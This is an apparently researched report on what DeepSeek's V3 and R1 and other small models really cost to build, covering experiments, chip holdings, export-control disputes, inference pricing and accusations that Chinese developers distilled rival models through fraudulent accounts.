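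The cheap projects can honestly report only the cost of fine-tuning, since Alibaba gives the base model away and later users don't pay for its pretraining. But someone had to do that pretraining first, and "small" describes the size of the finished model, not the computation used to train it. The student also benefits from the teacher's training, though the student's cost shouldn't include all of it, because one teacher can be used to train any number of students.

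### Training past the compute-optimal point

Alibaba used as much computation to train a 32-billion-parameter model as DeepSeek used to train V3. With a fixed amount of compute, a developer can train a large model on less text or a small one on more. Researchers at DeepMind found in 2022 that, for a given amount of compute, a model predicts text best when trained on roughly 20 tokens per parameter, a balance known as compute-optimal. A 32-billion-parameter model would need 640 billion tokens to meet that ratio, and Alibaba used 28 times as many.

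By the same rule, 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations would have been enough to train a model with about 170 billion parameters on 3.4 trillion tokens, and that model should have been better. But at two operations per parameter, it would need more than five times as much arithmetic to generate each token. Once users had generated about 12.5 trillion tokens, the small model would have saved as much computation as its training took. At 16 bits per parameter, the small model also fits in the 80 gigabytes of a single H100, whereas the larger one would need at least five H100s.

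Developers accept less efficient training to get a model that is cheap to run. Low running costs matter more for reasoning models, which give long answers, and during reinforcement learning. The tradeoff also suits open-weight models, because many people who download them have only one GPU.

Qwen3 took this much further. Alibaba trained every size on about 36 trillion tokens, which for the 1.7-billion model is around 21,000 tokens per parameter, a thousand times the compute-optimal ratio. Its *Qwen3 Technical Report* lists which of the older Qwen2.5 base models each new one roughly equals. The rule of six shows how much computation went into each:

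| Qwen3 base model | Operations | Comparable Qwen2.5 model | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 3.7 × 10²³ | 3 billion | 3.2 × 10²³ |
| 4 billion | 8.6 × 10²³ | 7 billion | 7.6 × 10²³ |
| 8 billion | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 14 billion | 1.5 × 10²⁴ |
| 14 billion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 32 billion | 3.5 × 10²⁴ |
| 32 billion | 6.9 × 10²⁴ | 72 billion | 7.8 × 10²⁴ |

Alibaba's new models are about half the size of the older models they match, but the computation used to train each one was within 15% of that used for its older counterpart. Halving the size therefore saved computation mostly in running the models, not in training them. Alibaba made some further progress, since the new models beat the larger old ones on many science and programming tests. With so much text per parameter, they would probably have fallen short of the old models if Alibaba had not also improved the text.

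### Better text, and where it came from

Phi-4, which Microsoft released in December 2024, is the clearest attempt to make a small model strong through the choice of training text. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) describes a model with 14 billion parameters trained on about 10 trillion tokens. Synthetic text, written by another language model, made up 40% of the training tokens, and web pages that a model had rewritten made up another 15%. The synthetic part contained only 290 billion different tokens, so training went through them almost 14 times. In trials, repeating synthetic text had worked better than adding new web pages.

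Microsoft started from filtered web pages, books and code, and had the generating model turn passages into exercises, criticise its own drafts and revise them. For questions without a trusted answer, Microsoft generated several answers and kept the most common. It tested generated code by running it. Abdin and colleagues argue that such text is easier for a model to learn from than human writing. For example, a person may put the final answer to a problem first, where a model that predicts one token at a time can't work it out.

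This checking probably explains how Phi-4 beat its teacher, GPT-4o, on some tests. It scored 56.1% on GPQA, compared with GPT-4o's 50.6%, and 80.4% on the MATH competition problems, compared with 74.6%. Memorised test questions are unlikely to explain its mathematics scores, because Phi-4 also did better than much larger models on two American school mathematics competitions held in November 2024, after Microsoft had finished collecting its data.

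*Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey of reasoning models, reports that Phi-4 trained for 21 days on 1,920 H100s. That is 968,000 GPU-hours, or $1.9 million at $2 each. The rule of six gives 8.4 × 10²³ operations, a quarter of V3's, so Phi-4 was cheaper to train than V3 as well as smaller. The $1.9 million excludes the cost of generating the synthetic text, about 400 billion tokens. If GPT-4o had written all of it at OpenAI's list price of $10 per million tokens, it would have cost $4 million, twice as much as the training. Microsoft surely paid less, but generating the text could still have been a large part of the real cost.

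Nearly all the strong small models of this period had a teacher somewhere:

| Model | Pretraining tokens | Operations | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 10 trillion | 8.4 × 10²³ | GPT-4o, mainly |
| Gemma 3 27B (Google) | 14 trillion | 2.3 × 10²⁴ | A model Google did not name |
| Qwen3-14B | 36 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | Larger Qwen3 models |
| QwQ-32B | 18 trillion | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | None disclosed |

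Google and Alibaba used distillation at different stages of training. Google used it in pretraining, where Gemma 3 learned from a teacher model's probabilities. Alibaba distilled the small Qwen3 models in post-training, but it also used earlier models to prepare their pretraining text. Qwen2.5-VL, a model that can process images, extracted text from PDF documents, and specialised mathematics and programming models helped to write trillions of tokens of textbooks, questions and code. QwQ-32B then supplied reasoning examples for training the largest Qwen3 models, which were used as teachers for the small ones. A small Qwen3 model therefore depends on computation used for at least two generations of other models.

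*Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) pretrained small models with teachers of various sizes and found that even a teacher weaker than the student could help. In one test with 300 billion training tokens, a student did better with a teacher of 3.8 billion parameters than with one of 8 billion. These experiments were far smaller than Gemma 3's training. They also concern predicting ordinary text, so they don't conflict with the evidence from Sky-T1 and Bespoke-32B that a better teacher produces better reasoning.

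### Where small models fall short

Small models are weakest at recalling facts. On SimpleQA, a test of short questions about obscure facts, Phi-4 scored 3.0%, its predecessor Phi-3 7.6%, Llama 3.3 70B 20.9% and GPT-4o 39.4%. Microsoft had also trained Phi-4 to decline questions it couldn't answer, which probably explains why it scored below Phi-3, but not why it scored so far below GPT-4o. Similarly, OpenAI's small reasoning model, o1-mini, beat V3 by 63.6% to 39.2% on AIME 2024 but lost to it by 24.9% to 7.0% on SimpleQA. A model has to store facts such as a person's date of birth in its parameters, because it can't work them out step by step as it can a proof.

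Training on synthetic text alone can weaken a model's general knowledge. Abdin and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model this way. It scored 12.1 points higher than Phi-3 on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, but 14.8 points lower on TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions. Adding rewritten web pages to the training data halved the gap on TriviaQA. The final mixture therefore kept ordinary web pages, even though a mixture with more synthetic text did slightly better on average.

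Small models have since become much better at mathematics. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) lists a score of 81.3% on AIME 2025 for an updated Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters. Alibaba's flagship, with 235 billion parameters, had scored 81.5% that spring. Other abilities still depend more on size. The original 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored only slightly higher than the 4-billion one on AIME (67.3% against 65.6%), but more than twice as high on Arena-Hard (29.1% against 13.7%), where another model judges answers to varied and difficult requests from users. On SuperGPQA, which tests graduate-level knowledge across many subjects, the larger model scored 35.8% and the smaller 32.0%.

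There is some evidence that small models also do worse on unfamiliar tasks. Microsoft wrote a set of mostly original questions to guide Phi-4's development. Phi-4 scored 56.2% on these, below Qwen2.5-72B at 64.6% and GPT-4o at 72.4%, even though it had beaten GPT-4o on the public science and mathematics tests. Phi-4 was also poor at following detailed instructions, scoring 63.0% on IFEval compared with 78.7% for a Qwen2.5 model of the same size, so its training on textbook-style questions may explain its weaknesses as much as its number of parameters does. It had shown no such weakness on the new mathematics competitions, so it could evidently handle new problems of a kind it had practised.

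The evidence on small models is thinnest for long agent tasks, in which a model uses tools and takes many steps towards a goal. DeepSeek tested its six distilled models only on mathematics, science questions and self-contained programming problems, and the s1 and Sky-T1 projects did much the same. The distilled models had little chance to learn anything else from R1, because their training examples averaged 1.0 exchanges with the user in mathematics and 1.1 in programming. DeepSeek warned that such short exchanges might limit R1 itself in longer conversations. R1 scored 49.2% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, which was only modestly better than V3's 42.0% because DeepSeek had not yet done much reinforcement learning on such work. Cursor trained a model for long programming tasks, but it started from one of the largest open-weight models available.

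## What the training figures leave out

DeepSeek's figures of $5.576 million for V3 and $294,000 for R1 cover only the GPU time for runs that worked. A company developing the same models from scratch would also pay for experiments, staff and data, and it would need many more chips than a single run uses. Running the finished models would take further computation. Outsiders have estimated most of these costs, but few of the estimates are firm.

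### Experiments and failed runs

The tests described in DeepSeek's V3 technical report give a minimum cost for its experiments. While designing V3, DeepSeek tested load balancing, two-token prediction and 8-bit arithmetic, each on a pair of models with about 230 billion parameters apiece. The six models trained on about 4 trillion tokens in total. At the speed DeepSeek had reached with V2, a model of similar size, this training would have taken about 700,000 GPU-hours and cost $1.4 million, a quarter of V3's reported total. DeepSeek surely ran many more tests than it published.

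Nathan Lambert, who works on open models at the Allen Institute for AI, guessed in Interconnects that the pretraining experiments used 2 to 4 times as much compute as the reported run. At $2 per GPU-hour, that would add $11 million to $21 million to the reported $5.6 million. His sentence could also mean that the experiments and the final run together used 2 to 4 times the reported amount. Across both readings, the total ranges from $11 million to $27 million.

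Lambert based the guess on developers' common practice of training thousands of small models, usually with 1 to 7 billion parameters, to find out which ideas work before risking a large run. Training a thousand models with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens each would take about 4% of the compute used in V3's pretraining. Training a single 7-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens would take more than 1% of that, so 160 to 310 such models would account for all the compute in Lambert's guess. The guess is plausible for a company that tests its ideas thoroughly, but only DeepSeek could confirm it.

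Post-training needs trials too. Lambert's team fine-tuned about 1,000 models before settling on the recipe for Tülu 3, a post-trained version of Llama, and a cost table like DeepSeek's would include only one of them. A thousand runs the size of V3's post-training would cost $10 million, though DeepSeek may have made fewer trials or used smaller models. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* describes a failed attempt to train with a grader that scored each step of the reasoning instead of the final answer. The $294,000 figure for R1 excludes that attempt and the long reinforcement learning run on Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter model.

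OpenAI in 2024 is the best-documented case of a whole company's research spending. Epoch AI started from figures that OpenAI had shown investors and that later reached the press, which put training compute at $3 billion and research compute at $1 billion. OpenAI had spread the research cost over several years in its accounts. Epoch AI guessed that this meant two years, so it doubled the research figure to $2 billion and added training compute, for a total of $5 billion in research and development. It estimated that the final training runs of released models cost about $500 million, or a tenth of that total.

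The guess about accounting matters little, because without the doubling the share would be 12.5%. The cost of GPT-4.5, OpenAI's largest model of the period, adds more uncertainty. Epoch AI assumed it trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour. The low ends of those ranges give a cost of $130 million, and the high ends give $1.2 billion. The investor figures also included projections for the last quarter of the year.

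Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), disclosed their research compute when they went public in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model whose cost is very uncertain. Without its video models, the share would be about 12%, or somewhat more if Denain and Wu could also exclude the research behind them. All three companies therefore spent roughly 4 to 10 times as much on research compute as on final runs. Lambert's guess implies a factor of 2 to 5 for V3, which looks low by comparison, but a company's yearly budget also covers research unrelated to its next model.

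### DeepSeek's chips

Patel and colleagues' estimate of $1.6 billion for servers and $944 million for operating them covers four types of chip. *DeepSeek*, an article on the German technology site heise, lists 10,000 H100s, 10,000 H800s, 30,000 H20s and 10,000 older A100s. The H20, a later export model, has about 15% of the H100's peak speed, and the A100 has about a third. In peak speed, the 60,000 chips are equivalent to about 28,000 H100s. Some may not have arrived by January 2025, since Patel and colleagues write that DeepSeek had many H20s on order.

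These estimates are uncertain. Patel and colleagues say they are confident only that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware, though their estimate for the servers is three times that figure. Amodei valued 50,000 Hopper chips at around $1 billion, but he took the number of chips from press reports of the same analysis. Lambert cites estimates ranging from 20,000 to 50,000 GPUs, measured in A100s. DeepSeek's own publications account for only a few thousand GPUs. They report 2,048 for training V3 and an average of about 1,800 for answering users in February 2025.

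A much lower count appeared in July 2026, when a transcript leaked of a May meeting between DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and investors. According to the version published by the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网, *梁文锋投资者交流会* (2026), DeepSeek had computing power equivalent to about 20,000 H-series chips at the time of the meeting. *DeepSeek* (2026), a summary on a Serbian news site, adds that most of it had arrived in the previous month or two. If so, DeepSeek had the equivalent of fewer than 10,000 such chips for most of the time since V3, about a third of what the 2025 estimate implies.

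The transcript is an imperfect source because speech-recognition software produced it, AI edited it, and DeepSeek has not confirmed it. However, an institution that invested in DeepSeek verified it for *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么* (李 and 温, 2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper *National Business Daily*. Part of the gap may arise because the 2025 estimate included chips that belong to High-Flyer. Liang was also telling investors that a shortage of compute was the main thing holding DeepSeek back, so he had little reason to overstate how much it had.

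DeepSeek's chip holdings have probably grown since then, though this doesn't change what V3 cost in 2024. Fortune (2026) reports that DeepSeek raised $7 billion in June in its first outside financing, and ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* says that Huawei had allocated it 16,000 Ascend 950 chips.

### The dispute over H100s

The most contested part of the estimate is the 10,000 H100s, because US rules have barred their sale to China since their release. Heise describes them as grey-market imports, and Amodei argued that if DeepSeek had any, someone must have smuggled them. On the day its shares fell, however, Nvidia described the compute behind DeepSeek's work as "fully export control compliant", according to The Standard's *Nvidia says DeepSeek advances prove need for more of its chips*.

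In June 2025 a senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had obtained H100s after the US export ban and had tried to use shell companies to evade the rules. The number of chips was unknown, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI firm DeepSeek reportedly using shell companies*. Nvidia replied that its own review indicated that DeepSeek had used "lawfully acquired" H800s, not H100s, Asia Times reported. Neither side was neutral, since Nvidia was defending its sales in China and the official was accusing DeepSeek of helping the Chinese military.

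Later evidence supports the official's general claim that DeepSeek has used banned chips. In the leaked transcript, Liang says DeepSeek can "acquire some noncompliant chips", in ChinaTalk's translation. In November 2026, Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* examined the published parameters of Chinese models for traces of the random numbers that training starts from. The traces in DeepSeek's earlier model matched Nvidia's Hopper chips, while those in its 2026 models matched Blackwell, the next generation, which the US also bars from China.

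Evidence that DeepSeek trained V3 on Hopper chips can't settle whether it used H100s or H800s, because both are Hopper chips. The answer wouldn't change the $5.6 million training figure much, since the two have the same peak speed. It matters more for judging whether export controls worked.

### Why the servers are not an extra cost

The $5.6 million is based on a rental price, which already covers the owner's cost of buying and running the chips. Readers sometimes add the price of the servers, which counts the hardware twice. If the $1.6 billion and the $944 million cover four years of constant use of 60,000 GPUs, the cost is about $1.20 per GPU-hour, averaged over all four kinds of chip. At that rate, V3's 2.788 million GPU-hours would cost $3.4 million, less than DeepSeek's own figure.

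The real cost would be higher because no company keeps all its chips busy all the time. If the GPUs stood idle for 40% of those four years, the cost per hour of use would rise to $2, the price DeepSeek assumed. So the large hardware estimate and the small training figure are compatible. V3's final run used about half a percent of the GPU hours that 60,000 GPUs can provide in a year.

A developer that owns many chips can start a large run whenever it likes and test ideas while the run continues. The rental calculation leaves out this advantage. A newcomer with $5.6 million could rent the hours but would have no chips in reserve.

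### Staff, data and earlier models

Patel and colleagues put DeepSeek's staff at about 150 in January 2025, and Lambert counted 139 technical authors on the V3 report. Lambert thought their pay could easily exceed $10 million a year, which seems cautious because it works out at about $72,000 each. Patel and colleagues had heard of offers above $1.3 million for promising candidates. If all 150 staff earned that much, the total would be $195 million. Seven months passed between V2 and V3, so even $10 million a year would add about $6 million, slightly more than the cost of the final run.

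DeepSeek has not published what its data cost. It had to collect and filter V3's training text and check it for test questions. In mathematics alone, it removed about six million texts that overlapped with tests. Some of this work takes more staff time than GPU time, so its cost may already be counted in payroll.

The cost of earlier models is easier to estimate. DeepSeek trained its 67B model on 2 trillion tokens and V2 on 8.1 trillion. The final runs cost about $1.2 million and $2.8 million at the GPU-hours per token that DeepSeek reported for each model. V3 inherited latent attention and most of its expert design from V2. Patel and colleagues say that latent attention took a team several months to develop. It isn't clear how much of that work to charge to V3, because V2 had already used latent attention and R1 would use it again.

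The cost figures also leave out any help DeepSeek got from Nvidia. US congressman John Moolenaar wrote in January 2026 that Nvidia's engineers had helped DeepSeek get more out of its H800s. He relied on records obtained from Nvidia, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Worked to ‘Co-Design’ DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026). Capacity reports that his letter also cites internal reporting of 2.788 million GPU-hours for V3. That is exactly the total DeepSeek published, so it may have been copied from DeepSeek and may not be independent confirmation.

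Lambert estimated that a year of DeepSeek's operations cost closer to $500 million than to $5.5 million. Most of that estimate was for compute, so it depends on how many chips DeepSeek had. Renting 10,000 GPUs for a year at $2 an hour each would cost $175 million. If Liang's account of his chips is right, Lambert's figure is probably two or three times too high for early 2025.

### The cost of an answer

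Training figures also leave out inference compute, and reasoning models need a lot of it. DeepSeek tested R1 and GPT-4o on 366 problems from mathematics competitions held in 2024. R1 averaged 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem and solved 61.8%, while GPT-4o averaged 711 tokens and solved 24.7%. R1 used fewer than 7,000 tokens on easy problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest.

At $2.19 per million output tokens, R1's reasoning cost about 1.9 cents per problem. GPT-4o's answers cost about 0.7 cents each at $10 per million, OpenAI's list price by late 2024. R1 cost nearly three times as much per attempt, although its price per token was less than a quarter of GPT-4o's. The cost per problem solved was almost the same for both, about 3 cents.

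GPT-4o could not match R1 just by using more tokens. Taking the most common of 16 answers barely raised its score, even though the 16 answers together were longer than R1's reasoning. On AIME 2024, using 64 answers raised GPT-4o's score from 9.3% to 13.4%. R1's extra tokens were therefore worth paying for on hard mathematics, but on an easy question a user might pay for reasoning that doesn't change the answer.

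DeepSeek's cost of serving users soon exceeded its cost of training. At the end of February 2025, the company published one day's costs for serving V3 and R1 together, again assuming $2 per GPU-hour. The News' *DeepSeek boasts 545% daily profitability potential* gives the total as $87,072, or about 1,800 GPUs running all day. At that rate, DeepSeek would spend as much on serving users in 64 days as it did on V3's entire final training run, and would match R1's $294,000 training cost in less than four days. A full year of serving would cost $32 million.

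### What R1's price says about efficiency

OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for o1, about 27 times R1's price. That difference reflects the sellers' margins as well as efficiency, though many people took it as a measure of how much more efficient DeepSeek was. OpenAI has not published what o1 cost to run, so nobody outside the company can separate its running cost from its margin exactly. The prices of the ordinary models behind R1 and o1 give some idea.

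R1 has the same design and size as V3, for which DeepSeek charged $1.10 per million output tokens. SemiAnalysis believes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o, which sold for $10. DeepSeek charged twice as much per token for R1 as for V3, while OpenAI charged six times as much for o1 as for GPT-4o. If OpenAI had also only doubled the price, o1 would have cost $20, about 9 times as much as R1 instead of 27. OpenAI's pricing probably accounts for most of the remaining factor of three. Long answers cost somewhat more per token because the model has to keep more earlier text in memory, but that applies to R1 as well.

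In September 2024, OpenAI was the only company selling such a model, so it could charge a high price. Its overall margin was lower. Epoch AI put it at about 50%, based on 2024 revenue of about $3.7 billion and inference spending of $1.8 billion. That spending also covered free ChatGPT users, so the margin on paying customers must have been higher.

DeepSeek also had a large theoretical margin on R1. If it had charged R1's prices for every token on the day it reported, its revenue would have been $562,027, more than six times the cost of the GPUs. At that ratio, a million output tokens cost DeepSeek about 34 cents. A month earlier, Patel and colleagues had suspected that DeepSeek was selling inference at cost to win customers. DeepSeek's figures contradict this for R1 at its listed price, but not necessarily for the service as a whole. Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* explains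 that the website and app were free, V3 was cheaper than R1, and DeepSeek gave discounts at night. ChinaTalk later mistook the theoretical revenue for actual revenue and wrote that R1 had earned $562,027 on an average day.

Liang described a similar policy to investors in 2026. 李 and 温 report that DeepSeek sets its prices to recover the cost of its equipment in ten months and regards a sixfold profit as reasonable. The two figures are consistent if the equipment lasts five years. Liang said that higher prices would bring in more money because customers would use almost as many tokens. He also claimed that outside companies running DeepSeek's open models couldn't make a profit at its prices because their costs were higher. R1's low price is therefore due partly to efficiency and partly to DeepSeek's choice of margin.

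Patel and colleagues point out that Google released a considerably cheaper reasoning model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, a month before R1. It matched or beat R1 in the few test results Google published.

### Other cheap models of 2025

Several developers published low figures after DeepSeek, and each covers something different. In June 2025 MiniMax announced M1, a reasoning model, and gave a cost of $534,700 in its paper. That was the rent for 512 H800s over three weeks of reinforcement learning. It is comparable with R1's $294,000, which also omits the base model. The M1 figure also excludes further pretraining of its base model on 7.5 trillion tokens. The model has 45.9 billion active parameters, so this pretraining took about 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations, which would cost $3.3 million at V3's speed and price, six times the published figure. The $534,700 was less than half a percent of the $141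 million that MiniMax spent on research compute in the year to September 2025.

In November 2025, CNBC cited an unnamed source who put the cost of training Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model from Moonshot AI, at $4.6 million. Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, said the number was not official and that the cost was hard to state because so much of it was research and experiments. Moonshot pretrained the underlying K2 model, which has 32 billion active parameters, on 15.5 trillion tokens. At DeepSeek-V3's training speed and price, that would cost about $4.8 million, so the $4.6 million figure probably covers only pretraining.

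OpenAI gave no dollar figure for gpt-oss-120b, the larger of two open-weight models it released in August 2025. The model card reports that the training run took 2.1 million H100-hours, or $4.2 million at $2 an hour, and that the smaller model took slightly more than a tenth of that. The larger model's headline cost was therefore lower than V3's, even though OpenAI was one of the best-funded American developers. In post-training, OpenAI reused methods it had developed for o3, and it had a research budget that Epoch AI estimated at about $9 billion in compute for 2025. The $4.2 million is a reasonable estimate for the run itself, but it leaves out the earlier spending that made the run possible.

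### Matching the figure to the question

V3's $5.6 million covers a single run, so comparing it with the $5 billion OpenAI spent on research compute for many models in 2024 doesn't show that DeepSeek was 900 times as efficient. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4o's final run used 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁵ operations, only 3 to 15 times V3's pretraining compute.

Some critics of DeepSeek overstated the cost of V3 by putting it at $1.6 billion, which is an estimate for all the company's servers. Counting owned hardware this way would also imply that GPT-4o cost almost nothing to train, because OpenAI owned hardly any chips in 2024.

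Each of the published figures is useful for a particular question, and a fair comparison needs the same kind of figure from the rival:

| Question | DeepSeek | Basis | Nearest figure for a rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| What would it cost to repeat V3's final run? | $5.6 million | DeepSeek's GPU-hours | Llama 3.1 405B: $62 million |
| What did the successful runs that turned V3-Base into R1 cost? | $0.29 million | DeepSeek's GPU-hours | MiniMax-M1: $0.53 million |
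| What did V3's compute cost with experiments? | $11 million to $27 million | Lambert's guess | None published for a single model |
| What does a year of answering users cost? | $32 million | DeepSeek's GPU use on one day in February 2025 | OpenAI in 2024: $1.8 billion |
| What does the company spend in a year? | Up to about $500 million | Lambert's estimate, probably high | OpenAI in 2024: about $7 billion on compute alone |
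| What would all the servers cost to buy? | $1.6 billion, shared with High-Flyer | Estimate by Patel and colleagues | None for OpenAI, which rented its chips |

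## Whether the savings depended on rivals' models

The $5.6 million figure for V3 also leaves out anything DeepSeek may have gained from other companies' models. A student model can reach a given level with far less computation than its teacher needed, because it learns from the teacher's answers. If DeepSeek relied on such a teacher, its final run was still cheap, but the low cost wouldn't show that OpenAI or Anthropic had spent too much, because someone would have had to train the expensive teacher first.

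DeepSeek could have benefited from rivals' models in three ways. Its staff could have deliberately collected a rival's outputs and trained on them. AI-written text could have entered its training data by accident, since web pages now contain a lot of it. And OpenAI's o1 had already shown that reasoning could be trained, so DeepSeek knew the method was worth pursuing. Only deliberate collection breaks a rival's terms of use, but all three would make the costs of a company that follows a poor guide to the costs of the company that got there first.

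### The accusations

Within days of R1's release, media reports in January 2025 suggested that OpenAI researchers thought DeepSeek had trained it on the outputs of OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American. Nathan Lambert's *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, written for Interconnects a year later, describes a more specific accusation that DeepSeek had got around OpenAI's restrictions to obtain the reasoning that o1 hides from users. Neither account includes data that an outsider could check.

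In a memo of 12 February 2026 to the US House committee on China, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride on" American companies' capabilities, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026). OpenAI said it had seen accounts linked to DeepSeek employees reaching its models through disguised third-party services, and that it knew employees had written code to collect outputs automatically, as quoted in The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Reuters. According to Bloomberg's summary, the memo was about training R1's successor, so it is only indirect evidence about R1.

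Eleven days later, Anthropic published *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which attributes more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. DeepSeek accounted for a little over 150,000 of them, or about 1%. Some of its requests had Claude grade answers, which is useful for reinforcement learning, and others asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer. Anthropic based the attribution on internet addresses and on data attached to the requests, which it traced to specific DeepSeek researchers. Anthropic didn't date these exchanges or mention V3 or R1.

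The numbers for 2026 are much larger. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), from September, attributes 12.1 million exchanges to DeepSeek in 14 days of July, about 80 times the earlier total. For May to July, it attributes 23 million to Moonshot and 151 million to Alibaba. By Anthropic's account, DeepSeek also passed some of its own customers' requests to Claude without telling them and kept the exchanges for training. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an effort to extract its models' hidden reasoning that began in the same month. OpenAI linked parts of the effort to people associated with Moonshot. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, pointed out that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the link.

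All of this happened about eighteen months after R1 came out, so it can't explain how DeepSeek made R1. Some commentators have nevertheless used the later accounts to explain the earlier models. Just Security cited the February disclosures when it said that China's efficiency gains clearly "did not rest on engineering alone". Yusuf Mahmood, who has written on AI for the America First Policy Institute, told the House committee as fact that DeepSeek had created R1 through a distillation attack.

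In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA state that DeepSeek has run an organised campaign to distill US companies' models since at least late 2024 and used the results to train V3 and R1. They call the $5.6 million cost figure misleading because it omits the true cost of the data.

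The agencies' list of teacher models is a poor fit for the original V3 and R1. It has twelve entries and is said to cover late 2024 to mid-2025, but most of them, including Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and GPT-5, came out after R1. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, both after the stated period. The agencies may be counting DeepSeek's later updates under the names V3 and R1. Of the models on the list, GPT-4 and GPT-4o are the clearest candidates for teachers of the versions that moved the stock market.

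OpenAI and Anthropic have a commercial interest in these accusations, since DeepSeek undercuts their prices. Anthropic also supports export controls on chips and argues that people wrongly take Chinese progress as evidence that the controls have failed. China's Ministry of Commerce called the American allegations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies use too, the state-run Global Times reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026). Its response doesn't answer the charge of using false accounts. Anthropic's counts are specific enough to take seriously, but only Anthropic can check them against its logs.

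### DeepSeek's reply

DeepSeek answered the original suspicion in September 2025, when *Nature* published the R1 paper. It told the journal's referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* adds that V3-Base trained only on ordinary web pages and e-books, with no synthetic data. But DeepSeek noticed that some of the web pages contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, and it accepts that V3-Base may have learned from them indirectly. It denies deliberately including such text in the last phase of pretraining, when developers often add their best material.

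Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told Scientific American that the rebuttal was as convincing as any that a publication could offer. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, who refereed the paper, was not completely sure, but he thought other groups' replications showed that DeepSeek's method probably works without OpenAI's examples. DeepSeek has not released its training data, so outsiders cannot check the denial directly. Its statement to the referees also covered only reasoning examples from OpenAI. It did not address other companies' models or ordinary answers on subjects such as writing.

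DeepSeek also pointed to its reinforcement learning experiment on Qwen2-Math-7B, in which the model reached 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own post-trained version. Alibaba had released the base model in August 2024, a month before OpenAI previewed o1, so its training data could not have included any of o1's reasoning. DeepSeek's version also led on AIME 2025, by 18.1% to 4.6%, and memorised problems can't explain that result because the competition was held after the base model's release.

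The experiment rules out the idea that reinforcement learning works only by bringing out reasoning a model has already copied from o1. Older models could still have helped, because ChatGPT had been public since November 2022 and Alibaba's training text could easily have included its answers. The score of 22.3% is also little evidence of how R1-Zero, which started from a far larger model trained on newer text, reached 77.9%. The experiment has no bearing on whether DeepSeek used a rival's outputs in the later stages of R1's training.

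R1-Zero is better evidence, because it had no worked examples to copy and still came within two points of R1 on AIME 2024. If DeepSeek described that run accurately, copied reasoning added almost nothing to R1's mathematical ability after pretraining. It could have mattered more for programming and general requests, where R1 was much stronger than R1-Zero. DeepSeek attributes those gains to further reinforcement learning and to examples from its own models, but its account of the general examples is the hardest part for outsiders to test.

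### AI-written text on the web

DeepSeek admits to learning from rivals' outputs only by accident, from text on the web. Nobody has published an estimate of how much of V3's training text came from other models. One percent would be 148 billion tokens, more than 30 times the 4.3 billion in R1's fine-tuning data. The quality would be uneven, and little of it could have come from o1, because OpenAI hid its reasoning and had released the model only about two months before V3's training began.

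Such text could still have helped R1, because the base model has to solve some problems by itself before reinforcement learning can improve it. DeepSeek writes that V3-Base's mathematical and programming training text included a lot of written-out reasoning, which enabled the model to produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. DeepSeek doesn't say how much of that reasoning came from people and how much from other models.

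But every developer who collects text from the web gets this benefit. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) argues that a technique narrows a gap in compute only if it gives the developer with less compute a larger benefit. If both gain equally, a tenfold gap remains tenfold. Web contamination may therefore help explain why models trained in late 2024 were better than models trained on older text with the same compute, but it is a weak explanation for DeepSeek's advantage over American companies working at the same time.

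### Knowing that it could be done

OpenAI previewed o1 in September 2024 without publishing how it was trained, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later. Several other developers produced reasoning models within months. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners soon managed once one had shown it was possible. Its other example is AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, which a small academic team came close to reproducing within seven months of its release, despite limited public information.

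Knowing that reasoning could be trained must have been valuable to DeepSeek. Its first attempts, on small models, had failed, and a company with no reason to expect success might have stopped there. DeepSeek had introduced GRPO, its reinforcement learning method, in early 2024, so it did not need o1 to give it the idea. The supplement may also place the Qwen2-Math experiment before o1's launch, but the wording is ambiguous. The R1-Zero run came after the launch, because V3-Base was not ready until about December 2024.

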